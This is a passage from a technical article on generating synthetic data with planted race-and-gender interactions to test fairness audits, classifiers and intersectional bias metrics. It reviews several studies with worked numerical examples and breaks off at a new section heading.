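The standard recipe also settles the seventh number without asking. If it cuts all three variables at their medians, the contrast is always zero. The bell curve is symmetric, so each pattern of values is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which every value flips. An approved Black woman is the mirror image of a rejected white man, so the approval rate for Black women equals the rejection rate for white men. The approval rate for Black men likewise equals the rejection rate for white women. Putting these into the contrast gives

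(1 − rate(0,0)) − (1 − rate(0,1)) − rate(0,1) + rate(0,0) = 0.

Marchetti and Wermuth prove more generally that a joint distribution of binary variables has this mirror symmetry if and only if every interaction among an odd number of variables is zero. When the cuts are not at the median, the contrast can be nonzero, much as the lenient and strict lenders in the last section had different contrasts with the same scoring rule. But the means and correlations still determine its size, so the researcher cannot choose it.

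### A feature that reveals only the combination

An auditor can miss a proxy feature for the same reason. Suppose race and gender are balanced and independent, and a feature X equals 1 for Black men and white women, the people the toy classifier in the first section accepts, and 0 for everyone else. X has zero correlation with each attribute, so an auditor who screens features against one attribute at a time would not flag it. A model could then use X to reproduce that classifier's decisions without race or gender as an input.

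Normal variables cut at their medians cannot produce this feature. A quarter of the population are Black men with X = 1, so mirror symmetry would require another quarter to be white women with X = 0, but there are none. A researcher who tests an audit only on data from the standard recipe with median cuts would not learn whether the audit can detect such a proxy.

The correlation is exactly zero only because the attributes are balanced. If 30% of people are women, X is 1 for 70% of Black people and 30% of white people, and the usual screening would flag it. Perfectly hidden proxies are therefore probably rare in real records, though weaker proxies could be partly hidden.

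### Three ways to specify an interaction

The most direct remedy is to write down the probability of every cell. In Table B, each subgroup is a quarter of the population. Approved Black women make up 0.10 of all applicants, and rejected Black women make up 0.15. For each of the other three subgroups, the shares of all applicants are 0.15 approved and 0.10 rejected. The researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into eight intervals with these lengths, draws a random number in that range, and picks the cell whose interval contains it.

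This gets unwieldy quickly, because ten binary variables already have 1,024 cells. Wong and Ben Chaouch find the probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It either finds a set that matches the requested means and correlations or proves that there is none. Once the subgroup sizes are fixed, the interaction contrast is also a linear equation, so a researcher could add it to the system. The researcher should still check the solution for empty subgroups before using it. Wong and Ben Chaouch prove that any achievable set of means and correlations for ten variables can be matched with at most 56 non-empty cells, and such a solution would leave most subgroups empty.

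Another option is a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of each cell's probability as a sum of terms for single variables, pairs, triples and so on. In Marchetti and Wermuth's version, each variable is coded as 1 or −1, and each term is a coefficient times the product of its variables. If the three-way coefficient is 0.55 and all the others are zero (apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1), the lender approves 75% of Black men and white women and 25% of Black women and white men. Both single-attribute gaps are zero and the contrast is −1. With many attributes, this is easier than listing cells, because the researcher can set most of the higher-order terms to zero. But the three-way coefficient sets the interaction in log-odds, so the researcher still has to calculate the contrast in approval rates.

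The third option is an equation with a product term. With 0/1 coding, the hidden proxy above is

X = R + G − 2 × R × G,

where R is race and G is gender. A noisy, continuous version is easier with −1/1 coding: multiply the two codes and add random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the feature averages 1 for white men and Black women and −1 for the other two subgroups. When the attributes are balanced, it has no correlation with either. This option combines well with the standard recipe, which can generate the ordinary features while the equation adds the interaction. The causal generators in the next section build whole datasets from such equations.

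### Correlated attributes change the single-attribute gaps

So far, race and gender have mostly been independent. If the correlation between them is φ and each is split evenly, Black women and white men each make up (1 + φ)/4 of the population, and Black men and white women each make up (1 − φ)/4. When φ is positive, a larger share of women than of men are Black.

In Table A, the approval rate is 0.45 − 0.05φ for women and 0.55 + 0.05φ for men. In Table B, it is 0.5 − 0.1φ for women and 0.6 for men. Either way,

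gender gap = −0.1 × (1 + φ).

| φ | Gender gap, Tables A and B | Gender gap, Table C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.33 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 |

The lender's treatment of each subgroup is the same in every row, and so is the contrast. An auditor who compared two cities with different values of φ could still conclude that the lender is three times as biased against women in one as in the other. In Table A, the extra gap comes from the race penalty, which falls on more of the women when φ is higher. In Table C, the rates for men and women move together, so the gap stays at zero and the audit finds no bias at any value of φ.

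Fitting race and gender together in a linear regression removes the distortion. For balanced attributes, the gender coefficient is −0.1 for both A and B, whatever φ is. But the regression must include a product term to distinguish the two lenders.

A high correlation also makes the contrast harder to measure, because two of the subgroups shrink. With approval rates near one half, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − φ²). For 10,000 people, it rises from 0.02 when φ is 0 to 0.033 when φ is 0.8.

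### Estimating subgroup gaps from single-attribute measurements

Auditors often have enough people to measure single-attribute gaps but not enough to measure every subgroup. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask how much single-attribute gaps can reveal about gaps between subgroups. They measure unfairness as the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, and define intersectional unfairness as the largest value for any two subgroups.

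They prove that the intersectional unfairness for a decision is exactly the sum of the single-attribute values if the attributes are independent both in the whole population and among people who receive that decision. The firm in the last section, whose CV screen was biased by race and whose interviewers were biased by gender, is an example if one considers only who gets hired and the four subgroups are equal in size. White applicants are hired 1.33 times as often as Black applicants, and men 1.25 times as often as women. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.67, which is the ratio of the hiring rate for white men (0.40) to that for Black women (0.24).

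The second assumption effectively rules out an interaction on the ratio scale. It is much more restrictive if it has to hold for both decisions rather than one. Marchetti and Wermuth cite a result that if two binary variables are independent overall and within each level of a third, at least one of them is unrelated to the third. So if the assumption holds for both the approved and the rejected, at most one of two binary attributes can affect the decision. Molina and Loiseau call their own conditions too strong to expect in practice.

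The three tables show how well the sum works when the assumptions fail. The attributes are independent here, and the values are for approvals only.

| | Actual intersectional unfairness | Sum of single-attribute values |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Table B | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Table C | 0.41 | 0 |

For the general case, Molina and Loiseau prove an upper bound by adding an allowance to the sum:

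bound = sum of single-attribute values + 2√2 × s\*/√δ.

Here s\* measures how far the data are from satisfying the two assumptions, and is zero when both hold. The bound covers all but a share δ of comparisons, where each comparison picks a decision at random, then picks two people who received it and compares their subgroups. A very small subgroup can therefore be treated much worse than the bound suggests.

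At δ = 0.1, the value Molina and Loiseau use in their experiments, the allowance is about 8.9 times s\*. They give a counterexample with the same rates as the log-linear model above, 75% in two opposite subgroups and 25% in the other two. Both single-attribute values are zero and s\* is about 0.48, so the bound is about 4.25. An auditor would learn only that the rates probably differ by at most a factor of 70, when the actual factor is 3.

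They tested both the sum and the bound on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census. They trained a model to predict poverty and computed the true intersectional unfairness for 12 sets of eight sensitive attributes. The sum was reasonably close to the true value on average, but the bound was far too high. In samples of 100 to 2,000 people, the sum also converged much faster than a direct estimate that fills in missing subgroups with a prior assumption. With so few people, the prior largely determined the direct estimate.

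Their synthetic data gave a very different result. They drew 12 random joint distributions for ten binary attributes and a decision, with no pattern linking one subgroup's rate to another's. Each single-attribute rate was an average over 512 unrelated subgroups, so it ended up close to one half. The sum was therefore close to zero, and they left it off the graph. The good result on census data suggests that those attributes happened to combine roughly multiplicatively, which an auditor with only single-attribute measurements could not have known.

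Molina and Loiseau's better suggestion is to measure some combinations directly. Their algorithm starts with separate attributes and repeatedly merges them into groups. At each step it chooses the merger that gives the smallest s\*, as long as every combination within a group has at least one person for each decision. This improved the estimates on the census data. With enough records, all the attributes end up in one group and the estimate approaches the true value.

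### Checking the generated sample

A researcher should check the finished records as well as the settings, because several of the errors above occur when the records are generated from the settings. The figures below are for 10,000 records.

1. Compare each variable's distribution with the one requested. The share of an attribute that half the population holds should be within about 0.01 of 0.5. For continuous variables, Shukla and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the area between the requested and the actual cumulative curves.
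2. Calculate every pairwise correlation from the final variables, after any cuts. Chance typically accounts for errors of about 0.01. Wong and Ben Chaouch's 0.57 instead of 0.8 was far outside that range.
3. Find out whether the software replaced the latent correlation matrix with a nearby one, and if so, how much each correlation changed.
4. Count the people in every subgroup. For two balanced attributes, the counts should be close to 2,500 × (1 + φ) and 2,500 × (1 − φ).
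5. Calculate the four outcome rates and the interaction contrast, and compare them with the planted values. With equal subgroups and rates near one half, the contrast should usually be within 0.04.
6. Calculate the average of every feature in each of the four subgroups, and the contrast between those averages. Correlations with race and gender separately would miss a feature that reveals only the combination.
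7. Generate the data again with several different random seeds. Errors from chance will change sign from one run to the next, but an error in the recipe will stay.

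## Planting bias with structural equations and training classifiers on the result

A correlation matrix shows how strongly gender, income and approval are correlated, but not which causes which. Structural equations specify the causes. The researcher writes one formula for each variable, orders the formulas so that causes come before effects, and generates each record by computing the variables in that order.

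Suppose a lender scores applicants partly on income. G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and income is in thousands of dollars:

income = 40 − 4 × G + noise

score = 0.5 × income − 1 × G + noise.

Women earn $4,000 less on average, which lowers their average score by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. The lender also scores a woman 1 point lower than a man with the same income. The average gap is 3 points, of which 2 are an indirect effect of gender through income and 1 is a direct effect.

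The researcher can also separate the effects for one person, because the noise is recorded. A woman whose noise is +3 for income and −0.5 for the score has an income of 39 and a score of 18. If G changes to 0 in both equations and the noise stays the same, her income rises to 43 and her score to 21. If G changes to 0 only in the score equation, her income stays at 39 and her score rises to 19. Real records would contain only her actual income and score, not these alternatives.

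With linear equations, the two effects add up in the score, but they may not add up in approvals. If the cut-off is 20.5, this woman scores 19 with only the direct penalty removed and 20 with only the income gap removed, so she gets the loan only if both are removed.

### The equations of Bias on Demand

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a generator from equations of this sort, with a separate number for the strength of each bias. Every person has a binary sensitive attribute A, resources R such as salary or skill, and a further characteristic Q, such as the zone of a city they live in. A score S determines the outcome Y, for example whether the person repays a loan:

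A = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0

R = N₁ − hR × A

Q = the number of successes in K draws, each with probability sigmoid(hQ × A − aRQ × R)

S = aR × R − aQ × Q − hY × A + N₂

Y = 1 if S is above a cut-off, otherwise 0.

N₁ is noise from a gamma distribution, which is skewed like incomes, and N₂ is normal noise. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Parameters whose names start with "a" set ordinary relationships between variables, and those whose names start with "h" set the strength of each historical bias.

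The generator can also produce faulty records of the same people:

recorded R = R − mR × A + noise

recorded S = S − mY × A + noise.

The recorded outcome is 1 if the recorded S is above the cut-off, which is the average of the recorded scores. The researcher then plants a bias by changing one part of this system:

| Bias | Meaning | How the researcher plants it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | A affects a relevant variable, and in principle should not | Set hR, hQ or hY above zero |
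| Measurement | The variable is sound, but its record is skewed against one group | Set mR or mY above zero, and give the model the recorded version |
| Representation | The sample does not match the population | Delete people with A = 1, keeping those with low R |
| Omitted variable | The model lacks a relevant feature | Drop R from the features |

Dropping R does not create a disparity by itself. It makes the model rely more on Q, which matters if Q depends on A.

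Whether a gap counts as historical bias is partly a moral judgement. Baumann and colleagues say the label makes sense only if you believe the groups would have been equal in a fairer world. Someone who considers the existing differences legitimate would say the same equations describe reality accurately.

### What happened when they trained models

Baumann and colleagues generated data for college admissions and lending, and raised the strength of each bias from 0 to 9. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with and without A as an input.

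| Planted bias | Model with A | Model without A |
|---|---|---|
| Historical, on R: one group has lower skills because of past disadvantage | Selects that group less often | No change |
| Measurement, on R: a test understates one group's skills | No added unfairness, slightly lower accuracy | Unfair on every measure, and less accurate |
| Historical, on Y: women repay less often for structural reasons | Selects women less often | Equal selection rates |
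| Measurement, on Y: bank staff allow men more time to repay | Underrates women's true creditworthiness | Bias removed |

In both admissions examples, the college sees women score lower on a test. If the test understates women's skills by 10 points, removing gender (A) causes harm, because a model that has A as an input can learn to add the 10 points back. If women's skills really are lower, the difference is already in R, and removing A changes nothing. The college could not tell from its records which case it was in.

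They also tried separate cut-offs for each group. Cut-offs chosen to equalize selection rates succeeded in every experiment, but when the historical bias was on R, accuracy fell and the gaps in true-positive rates widened as the bias grew. Cut-offs chosen to equalize true-positive rates failed when the recorded outcomes were biased, because the rates were measured against those outcomes. An auditor with only those records would have judged the model fair and accurate when it was neither. Equalizing selection rates and removing A both worked in that case, since neither relies on the recorded outcome to define fairness. Baumann and colleagues warn that this success depends on their modeling the bias as a constant shift in the score. A bias that varied from person to person would be harder to undo.

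Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) also used the generator in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, to simulate a bank over ten quarters. A real bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but the generated records include that information. With moderate historical and measurement bias, a lending rule that experimented with borderline applicants and also counted the estimated value of refused loans did better on fairness than rules that only experimented, with little or no loss of profit.

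Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, adapted the generator to binary and categorical features, trained models on biased records and tested them on unbiased ones. Their method requires a description of the bias, including the probability that it occurs. With the correct description, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on unbiased data. With a true probability of 0.3, accuracy was highest when the method was also given 0.3, and small errors in that value reduced accuracy only slightly. They did not try to learn the bias and the classifier together because many combinations of the two would fit the records equally well, including some with biased classifiers.

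### Adding a second attribute and a product term

All these simulations use one binary sensitive attribute, so none of them can contain an interaction between race and gender. The generator is easy to extend. Let A₁ be 1 for Black applicants and A₂ be 1 for women, and replace the equation for the score with

S = aR × R − aQ × Q − b × A₁ − c × A₂ − d × A₁ × A₂ + N₂.

The researcher can correlate the two attributes as described in the previous section. The equations for R, Q and the faulty records can each have a product term too.

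The values of b, c and d are penalties in the score, not in the approval rate, so the researcher has to work out what they do to the four rates. Suppose that R and Q do not depend on race or gender, that the random part of the score is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that white men average 0.253 above the cut-off, which gives them a rate of 0.6. These penalties then reproduce the three tables of approval rates from earlier:

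| | b (Black) | c (woman) | d (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0 |
| Table B | 0 | 0 | 0.507 |
| Table C | 0.507 | 0.507 | −1.013 |

The negative value in the last row is a bonus that more than cancels one of the penalties. The result also depends on the cut-off, which Bias on Demand places at the average score. The penalty in Table B lowers that average, so with four equal subgroups, the result is the lowered version of Table B from the last section.

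Where the researcher puts the product term determines what kind of unfairness the data contain. With aR = 1 and the rest unchanged, a penalty of 0.507 in the score equation gives Black women fewer loans than other people with the same income. Moving the penalty to the equation for R gives Black women lower incomes, while the lender applies one rule to everybody. Both versions produce the same approval rates. But a model trained without race and gender would approve all four subgroups equally often in the score version, and would approve Black women less often in the income version.

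Sampling can create an interaction even when no equation contains bias. Suppose every subgroup has an approval rate of 0.5 and the score is R plus noise, both normal and each accounting for half the variance. If the researcher deletes the half of Black women with the higher R, the approval rate among those who remain is 0.25, so the contrast in the dataset is −0.25. An analyst who didn't know about the deletion could easily conclude that lenders treat Black women differently.

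### Other datasets with planted bias

Most other generators give up some of this control to make the data more realistic. *Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy, 2021) provides simulated Irish mortgage applications with 18 features, including occupation, household type, income and loan size. The largest dataset has 37,607 records. The sensitive attribute is age, with younger applicants as the disadvantaged group. Because age is continuous, the researcher can move the cutoff between young and old. The cutoff between good and bad borrowers is also adjustable. Moving these cutoffs changes how rare each group and outcome is, but no parameter controls the bias itself. A researcher who needs a gap of exactly 10 points, or an interaction of known size, would have to add it.

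Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, built the Bank Account Fraud suite from a bank's real records of online account applications. They added noise to the records to protect privacy and trained a generator on the result. With it they produced six datasets of one million applications each, with 30 features that include age, income and employment status, and built chosen types of bias into the variants. Fraud is rare, as it was at the bank, making up roughly 1% of applications. A subgroup that makes up 1% of a dataset would therefore have 10,000 members but only about 100 fraud cases, which limits how well anyone can measure error rates even in datasets this large.

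A researcher knows what Jesus and colleagues altered, but not what biases were already in the original records. Their checks of the generator included the distribution of each feature and the correlation between each pair of features, but these can't show whether the generator preserved an interaction. They also trained models on the generated data and tested them on the real data, and vice versa. If the generator failed to preserve an interaction, the models could predict less accurately in these tests, though an interaction affecting only a small subgroup would barely change the average.

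*FairSelect* has two sensitive attributes, race and gender. It models its data on a dataset for predicting glaucoma treatment, using that dataset's summary statistics for features such as blood pressure. In one of its datasets, the relationship between the clinical features and the outcome differs by subgroup, so a single model for everyone fits some subgroups badly. This interaction between subgroup and clinical features need not produce an interaction between race and gender in the outcome rates.

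The repairs worked better on synthetic data than on real data. On the synthetic datasets, a single repair narrowed the gap in error rates between subgroups by 0.0175 on average. When *FairSelect* applied the same set of repairs to real records of stroke risk, only 22.3% of attempts narrowed the gap, which widened by 0.072 on average. Each synthetic dataset contained the fault its repair was designed to fix, but nobody knew which faults the stroke data had.

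Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants to match totals published by the Palestine Monetary Authority. They generated the data under four causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. Their causal harm rate is the share of applicants who would get a different decision if their gender changed, counting only effects that run through paths the lender has declared unacceptable.

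| Causal graph | Men approved | Women approved | Causal harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, described as having no gender effect | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.012 |
| Gender acts only through debt and credit score, which the lender accepts | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.000 |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.430 |
| Penalty for people over 55, as a proxy for gender | 30.6% | 20.9% | 0.386 |

The equations do not quite match these descriptions. Gender appears in the debt and credit score formulas used for all four graphs, which would explain why the baseline has the same approval rates as the graph with accepted effects. More seriously, age is independent of gender in the equations. A penalty for people over 55 therefore affects men and women equally, and changing someone's gender could not trigger it, so a harm rate of 0.386 is hard to explain. Age can be a proxy for gender only if the two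 are correlated. To penalize older women specifically, the researcher could multiply the age penalty by gender, which would plant an interaction between two sensitive attributes.

Kareem and Çeliktaş also show how much a causal measure depends on the auditor's graph. When they left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the graph, the harm rate for the direct penalty fell from 0.430 to 0.012, and the audit missed the discrimination. Researchers running a simulation can copy the graph from the equations, but auditors of real records have to justify the graph they choose.

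### Detecting a proxy as its correlation rises

A feature can be a strong proxy for a sensitive attribute without influencing the model. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, tested which auditing methods can distinguish proxies that influence the model from those that don't. He generated 10,000 records with four normally distributed variables. X₁ and X₂ are independent of everything else, while X₃ and X₄ have a correlation γ that he raised from 0 to 1. The protected attribute Z is 1 when X₄ is positive and 0 otherwise. The model receives X₁, X₂ and X₃, but not X₄ or Z.

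In one case the target depends on X₁ + X₂ + X₃, so the model learns to use X₃, the proxy for Z. In the other it depends only on X₁ + X₂, so X₃ doesn't help the model predict the target, however closely X₃ tracks Z. The parameter γ is the correlation between X₃ and X₄, not between X₃ and Z as Mougan Navarro describes it. Because Z is made by thresholding X₄, its correlation with X₃ is at most 0.80.

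Each audit is a second classifier, called an inspector, used to predict Z. One inspector uses the model's input data, another uses the model's predictions, and a third uses the model's explanations, which are Shapley values. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature with a weight of zero always has a Shapley value of zero.

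When the model used X₃, all the inspectors detected the problem, though the inspector of predictions was less sensitive. When the model did not use X₃, the inspectors of predictions and explanations correctly found nothing, but the inspector of input data raised a false alarm.

The setup is simple enough that an ideal inspector's score can be calculated. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random person with Z = 1 above a random person with Z = 0. Guessing gives 0.5. For an inspector given X₃, the AUC is 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(γ/√2). For one given only the sum of the three features, the formula is the same except that √6 replaces √2.

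| γ | Input data, either case | Explanations, model uses X₃ | Predictions, model uses X₃ | Explanations or predictions, model ignores X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The predictions reveal less than an explanation does because X₁ and X₂ act as noise that hides the contribution of X₃, while an explanation separates the contributions of the features. In a related experiment, the weights of a linear inspector also identified which features were responsible.

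A model's explanations can differ between groups even when those differences cancel out in its predictions. Mougan Navarro gives the example of a model that adds two features whose distributions are swapped between the groups. The total has the same distribution in both groups, but the explanations differ. His US census data on commuting times show a similar pattern. For Asian and Black workers, the inspector trained on predictions had an AUC of 0.502, no better than guessing, while the one trained on explanations had an AUC of 0.677. Whether this is unfair is debatable, since two groups can receive the same predictions for different and legitimate reasons.

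In practice, a trained model rarely gives an irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero. Even a tiny weight produces Shapley values that vary with X₃, and an inspector that ignores scale, such as a decision tree, could use them to guess Z. The auditor should therefore check how large the contributions are as well as whether they differ.

For an intersectional audit, the inspector must predict the subgroup rather than one attribute at a time. Suppose a model relies on the feature from the last section that equals 1 for Black men and white women. An inspector that predicts race or gender alone would score 0.5, because the feature reveals only the combination. But an inspector that predicts whether a Black person is a woman or a man would be right every time.

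### The same data, different models

Planting an interaction in the training data does not guarantee that the model learns it. An additive logistic regression, one with a term for race and a term for gender but no product term, has to combine two separate effects on the log-odds. Trained on equal numbers from the four subgroups, it gives these probabilities of approval:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
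|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table B, actual rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Table B, additive model | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Table C, actual rates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Table C, additive model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On Table C, the bias does not show in the model's predictions at all. On Table B, the model lowers Black men and white women by 5 points each, although the data treated both groups like white men, and raises Black women and white men by 5 points each. The contrast shrinks from −0.2 to almost zero.

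The reason is that standard fitting makes the average prediction match the actual rate overall, for each race and for each gender. The additive model uses no other information about the outcome. Table A and the lowered version of Table B have the same averages, so training on either produces the same model, with rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. No audit of this model could show whether the data came from the lender that penalizes race and gender separately or the one that penalizes only Black women.

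Applying a cut-off to an additive model's predictions can reintroduce an interaction, as it did with the additive penalties earlier. If the additive model trained on Table B approves everyone with a predicted probability above 0.5, it rejects all Black women and nobody else. Researchers who want to know what a model learned should therefore compare its predicted probabilities, not its decisions, with the rates in the training data.

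Blanzeisky and colleagues treat underfitting, a model's failure to pick up patterns in the data, as a separate source of bias. They divide the share of a group that the model predicts will have the good outcome by the share that actually does. A result below 1 means the model underestimates the group. With average probabilities in place of shares, the ratio for Black women in Table C is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, because the additive model removes a bias that favoured them. In Table B the ratio is 1.12, so the same failure gives Black women a higher average probability of the good outcome than the lender did.

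A decision tree can reproduce both tables by splitting people by one attribute and then splitting each branch by the other, which gives every subgroup its own prediction. However, it may not learn Table C from the data. Most tree algorithms choose one split at a time based on immediate improvement, and splitting Table C by race alone gives two groups with a rate of 0.5 each. If the algorithm stops whenever a split does not help enough, it never reaches the second split. Table B avoids this problem because splitting by either attribute reveals a gap of 10 points.

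Logistic regression can also reproduce both tables if it has a feature that encodes the combination. Either a product term or a feature that equals 1 for Black men and white women is enough, and in Table C the latter works even without race or gender as inputs. An ordinary feature such as income can also encode the combination. When the researcher plants the interaction in the equation for R, the predictions of an additive model that receives R will reflect that interaction.

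An additive model may fail to correct a measurement bias even when it has the information to do so. Suppose a test understates the skills of Black women, and only theirs, by 10 points, and a linear model predicts true skill from the test score, race and gender. The model should add 10 points for Black women and none for anyone else. If the subgroups are equal in size and skills vary widely, the best it can do is add about 7.5 points for Black women and 2.5 for Black men and white women, and subtract 2.5 for white men. Baumann and colleagues found that a model with access to A can cope with a biased measurement, but with two attributes the model must also be able to represent their interaction.

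Experiments on real data are consistent with this, though they do not isolate interactions. On US income data, Mougan Navarro found less unequal treatment in decision trees with one or two levels than in deeper ones, and the difference stopped growing once the trees were complex enough. *FairSelect* trained seven types of model on the stroke data before applying any repair. A random forest and XGBoost, which also combines many trees, ranked patients by risk equally well, with an AUC of 0.824, but the gap in error rates across subgroups was 0.063 for the random forest and 0.500 for XGBoost.

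## Whether metrics and statistical tests find a planted interaction

A researcher who plants an interaction knows what an audit should report and can check whether it does. Kanubala and Valera ran this check on the metrics described as intersectional in the fairness literature. Rahul and colleagues ran it on statistical tests, including one they designed.

### Five loan datasets

Kanubala and Valera generate loan decisions with structural equations. They build on the work of Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, who treat the size and length of a loan as decisions in which a lender can also discriminate, and who left intersectional disparities for later. Gender G and race R are independent coin tosses, with 1 for women and for Black applicants. The other variables follow in order:

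education = −0.5 + noise

income = −4 + 3 × education + noise

savings = −4 + 1.5 × income (if income is positive) + noise

loan amount = 1 − b₁ × income − b₂ × savings + noise

duration = −1 − b₁ × income + loan amount + noise.

Every equation except the one for savings can also include terms for G, R and G × R. Each applicant gets a score that depends on income, savings, loan amount and duration, and the lender approves the loan if

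score ≥ 0.5 + 0.1 × [1 − λ × (νG × G + νR × R + νGR × G × R)].

The three weights in this cut-off define the type of bias. Kanubala and Valera drew 10,000 records once for each of five settings:

| Dataset | νG (gender) | νR (race) | νGR (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

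They then computed four metrics on the decisions, without training a model:

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | 1 − lowest subgroup rate ÷ highest subgroup rate |
| slift | ln(highest subgroup rate ÷ lowest subgroup rate) |
| elift | largest value of \|ln(subgroup rate ÷ overall rate)\| |
| Subgroup unfairness | largest value of (subgroup's share of the population) × \|subgroup rate − overall rate\| |

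The metrics slift and elift belong to a family called differential fairness. It extends a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of possible bias. A ratio of 80% corresponds to an slift of 0.22. Because the worst-case ratio is a direct function of slift, the two always rank datasets in the same order, so their agreement counts as one piece of evidence.

All the metrics were lowest for the dataset with no bias and increased across the datasets with single-axis, intersectional, multiple and compounded bias, in that order. Every metric also rose steadily as Kanubala and Valera strengthened either the additive biases or the interaction. They concluded that the metrics cannot separate an interaction from additive effects and that they respond more strongly to additive effects.

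### Why the scores do not show greater sensitivity to additive bias

The three tables of approval rates from earlier support the first conclusion but not the second.

| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| slift | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| elift | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Subgroup unfairness | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.025 |

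Tables A and C score the same on every metric, although A contains only additive effects and C only an interaction, so an auditor could not use these scores to tell the two lenders apart. Table B has the same single-attribute gaps as A but also contains an interaction. It scores the same as A on two metrics and higher on the other two, because Black women are the only subgroup in B that differs from the rest, which puts them further from the average than they are in A.

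Whether single-axis or intersectional bias scores higher therefore depends on how the researcher matches their sizes, and Kanubala and Valera did not match them. Their results include a counterexample, in which the single-axis and intersectional datasets each have one weight of 2.00 and the intersectional dataset scored higher.

A rough estimate of the actual effect sizes is possible from a later stage of the experiment, in which they trained a classifier on each dataset and published its accuracy and F1 score. F1 is twice the number of correct approvals, divided by that same number plus all the errors. It follows that

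(1 − accuracy) ÷ [2 × (1 − F1)]

is the average of the actual and predicted approval rates. This comes to 46% with no bias, 55% for single-axis, 63% for multiple, 50% for intersectional and 64% for compounded bias. Approvals rise with the planted bias, so it apparently favours women and Black applicants. The formula for the cut-off would have this effect if λ is positive, though the article gives no value for it.

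If only Black women gained in the intersectional dataset, the 4-point rise in the overall rate means they gained about 17 points. In the multiple dataset, the overall rate rose by 17 points, and with additive effects Black women would have gained twice that, about 34 points. The gap between the best- and worst-treated subgroups was therefore about twice as large in the multiple dataset, which is enough to explain its higher scores.

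The way Kanubala and Valera present the scores causes another problem. They rescale each metric across the five datasets with the formula

(score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score),

which always turns the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1. They take the zeros for the unbiased dataset as confirmation that the metrics do not raise false alarms. But the rescaling would produce a zero there whatever the original score was, as long as it was the lowest. Chance alone would give that dataset a worst-case ratio of about 0.04, because four subgroups of 2,500 people never have exactly the same approval rate. The rescaling also makes the curves for additive bias and for the interaction both run from 0 to 1, so they cannot show which bias a metric responds to more.

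### What happened after training a classifier

Kanubala and Valera trained a logistic regression on 75% of each dataset and computed eight metrics on the remaining 25%. Some of these metrics use true-positive or false-positive rates instead of approval rates. The classifier was about 94% accurate on every dataset.

The worst-case ratio and the ratio of false-positive rates were both above zero for the unbiased dataset. Kanubala and Valera call these results potential false positives. If they rescaled the scores as before, a biased dataset must have scored even lower. Chance is a likely explanation. The test set has 2,500 records, so an accuracy of 94.6% means 135 errors. If half of these are wrongful approvals, each subgroup has about 17, and one could easily have 13 and another 21 without any bias.

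They also conclude that the classifier amplified the bias, because most scores for multiple and compounded bias were higher than in the original data. Scores that were rescaled separately cannot be compared this way. Even without rescaling, a metric that compares the highest and lowest rates tends to rise when the sample shrinks from 10,000 to 2,500. As the previous section showed, a logistic regression without a product term cannot fully reproduce an interaction, so a low score on the intersectional dataset could come from the classifier rather than the metric.

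### A significance test does not change the comparison

Ferrara and colleagues replace the usual fixed threshold for unfairness with a significance test. They use a standard large-sample test if the subgroup and the rest of the population each contain at least 30 approvals and 30 rejections, and a Bayesian estimate otherwise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on this with a metric called significant excess, which counts a disparity only if it is too large to be sampling noise.

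Both compare a subgroup with everybody else. Black women's approval rate is 13 points below everybody else's in Table A and 20 points below in Table B. With 10,000 people, even the smaller gap is more than 11 standard errors, so the test would detect a disparity in both tables. It would be correct that Black women are treated differently from everybody else, but additive effects alone are enough to produce that difference.

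With two binary attributes, the simplest remedy is to calculate the interaction contrast from the same four rates. Kanubala and Valera define the contrast but leave it out of the metrics they test. Its standard error would be about 0.02 in their data, so the contrast would easily detect an interaction of 17 points.

### Why "worse than each part" is the wrong rule

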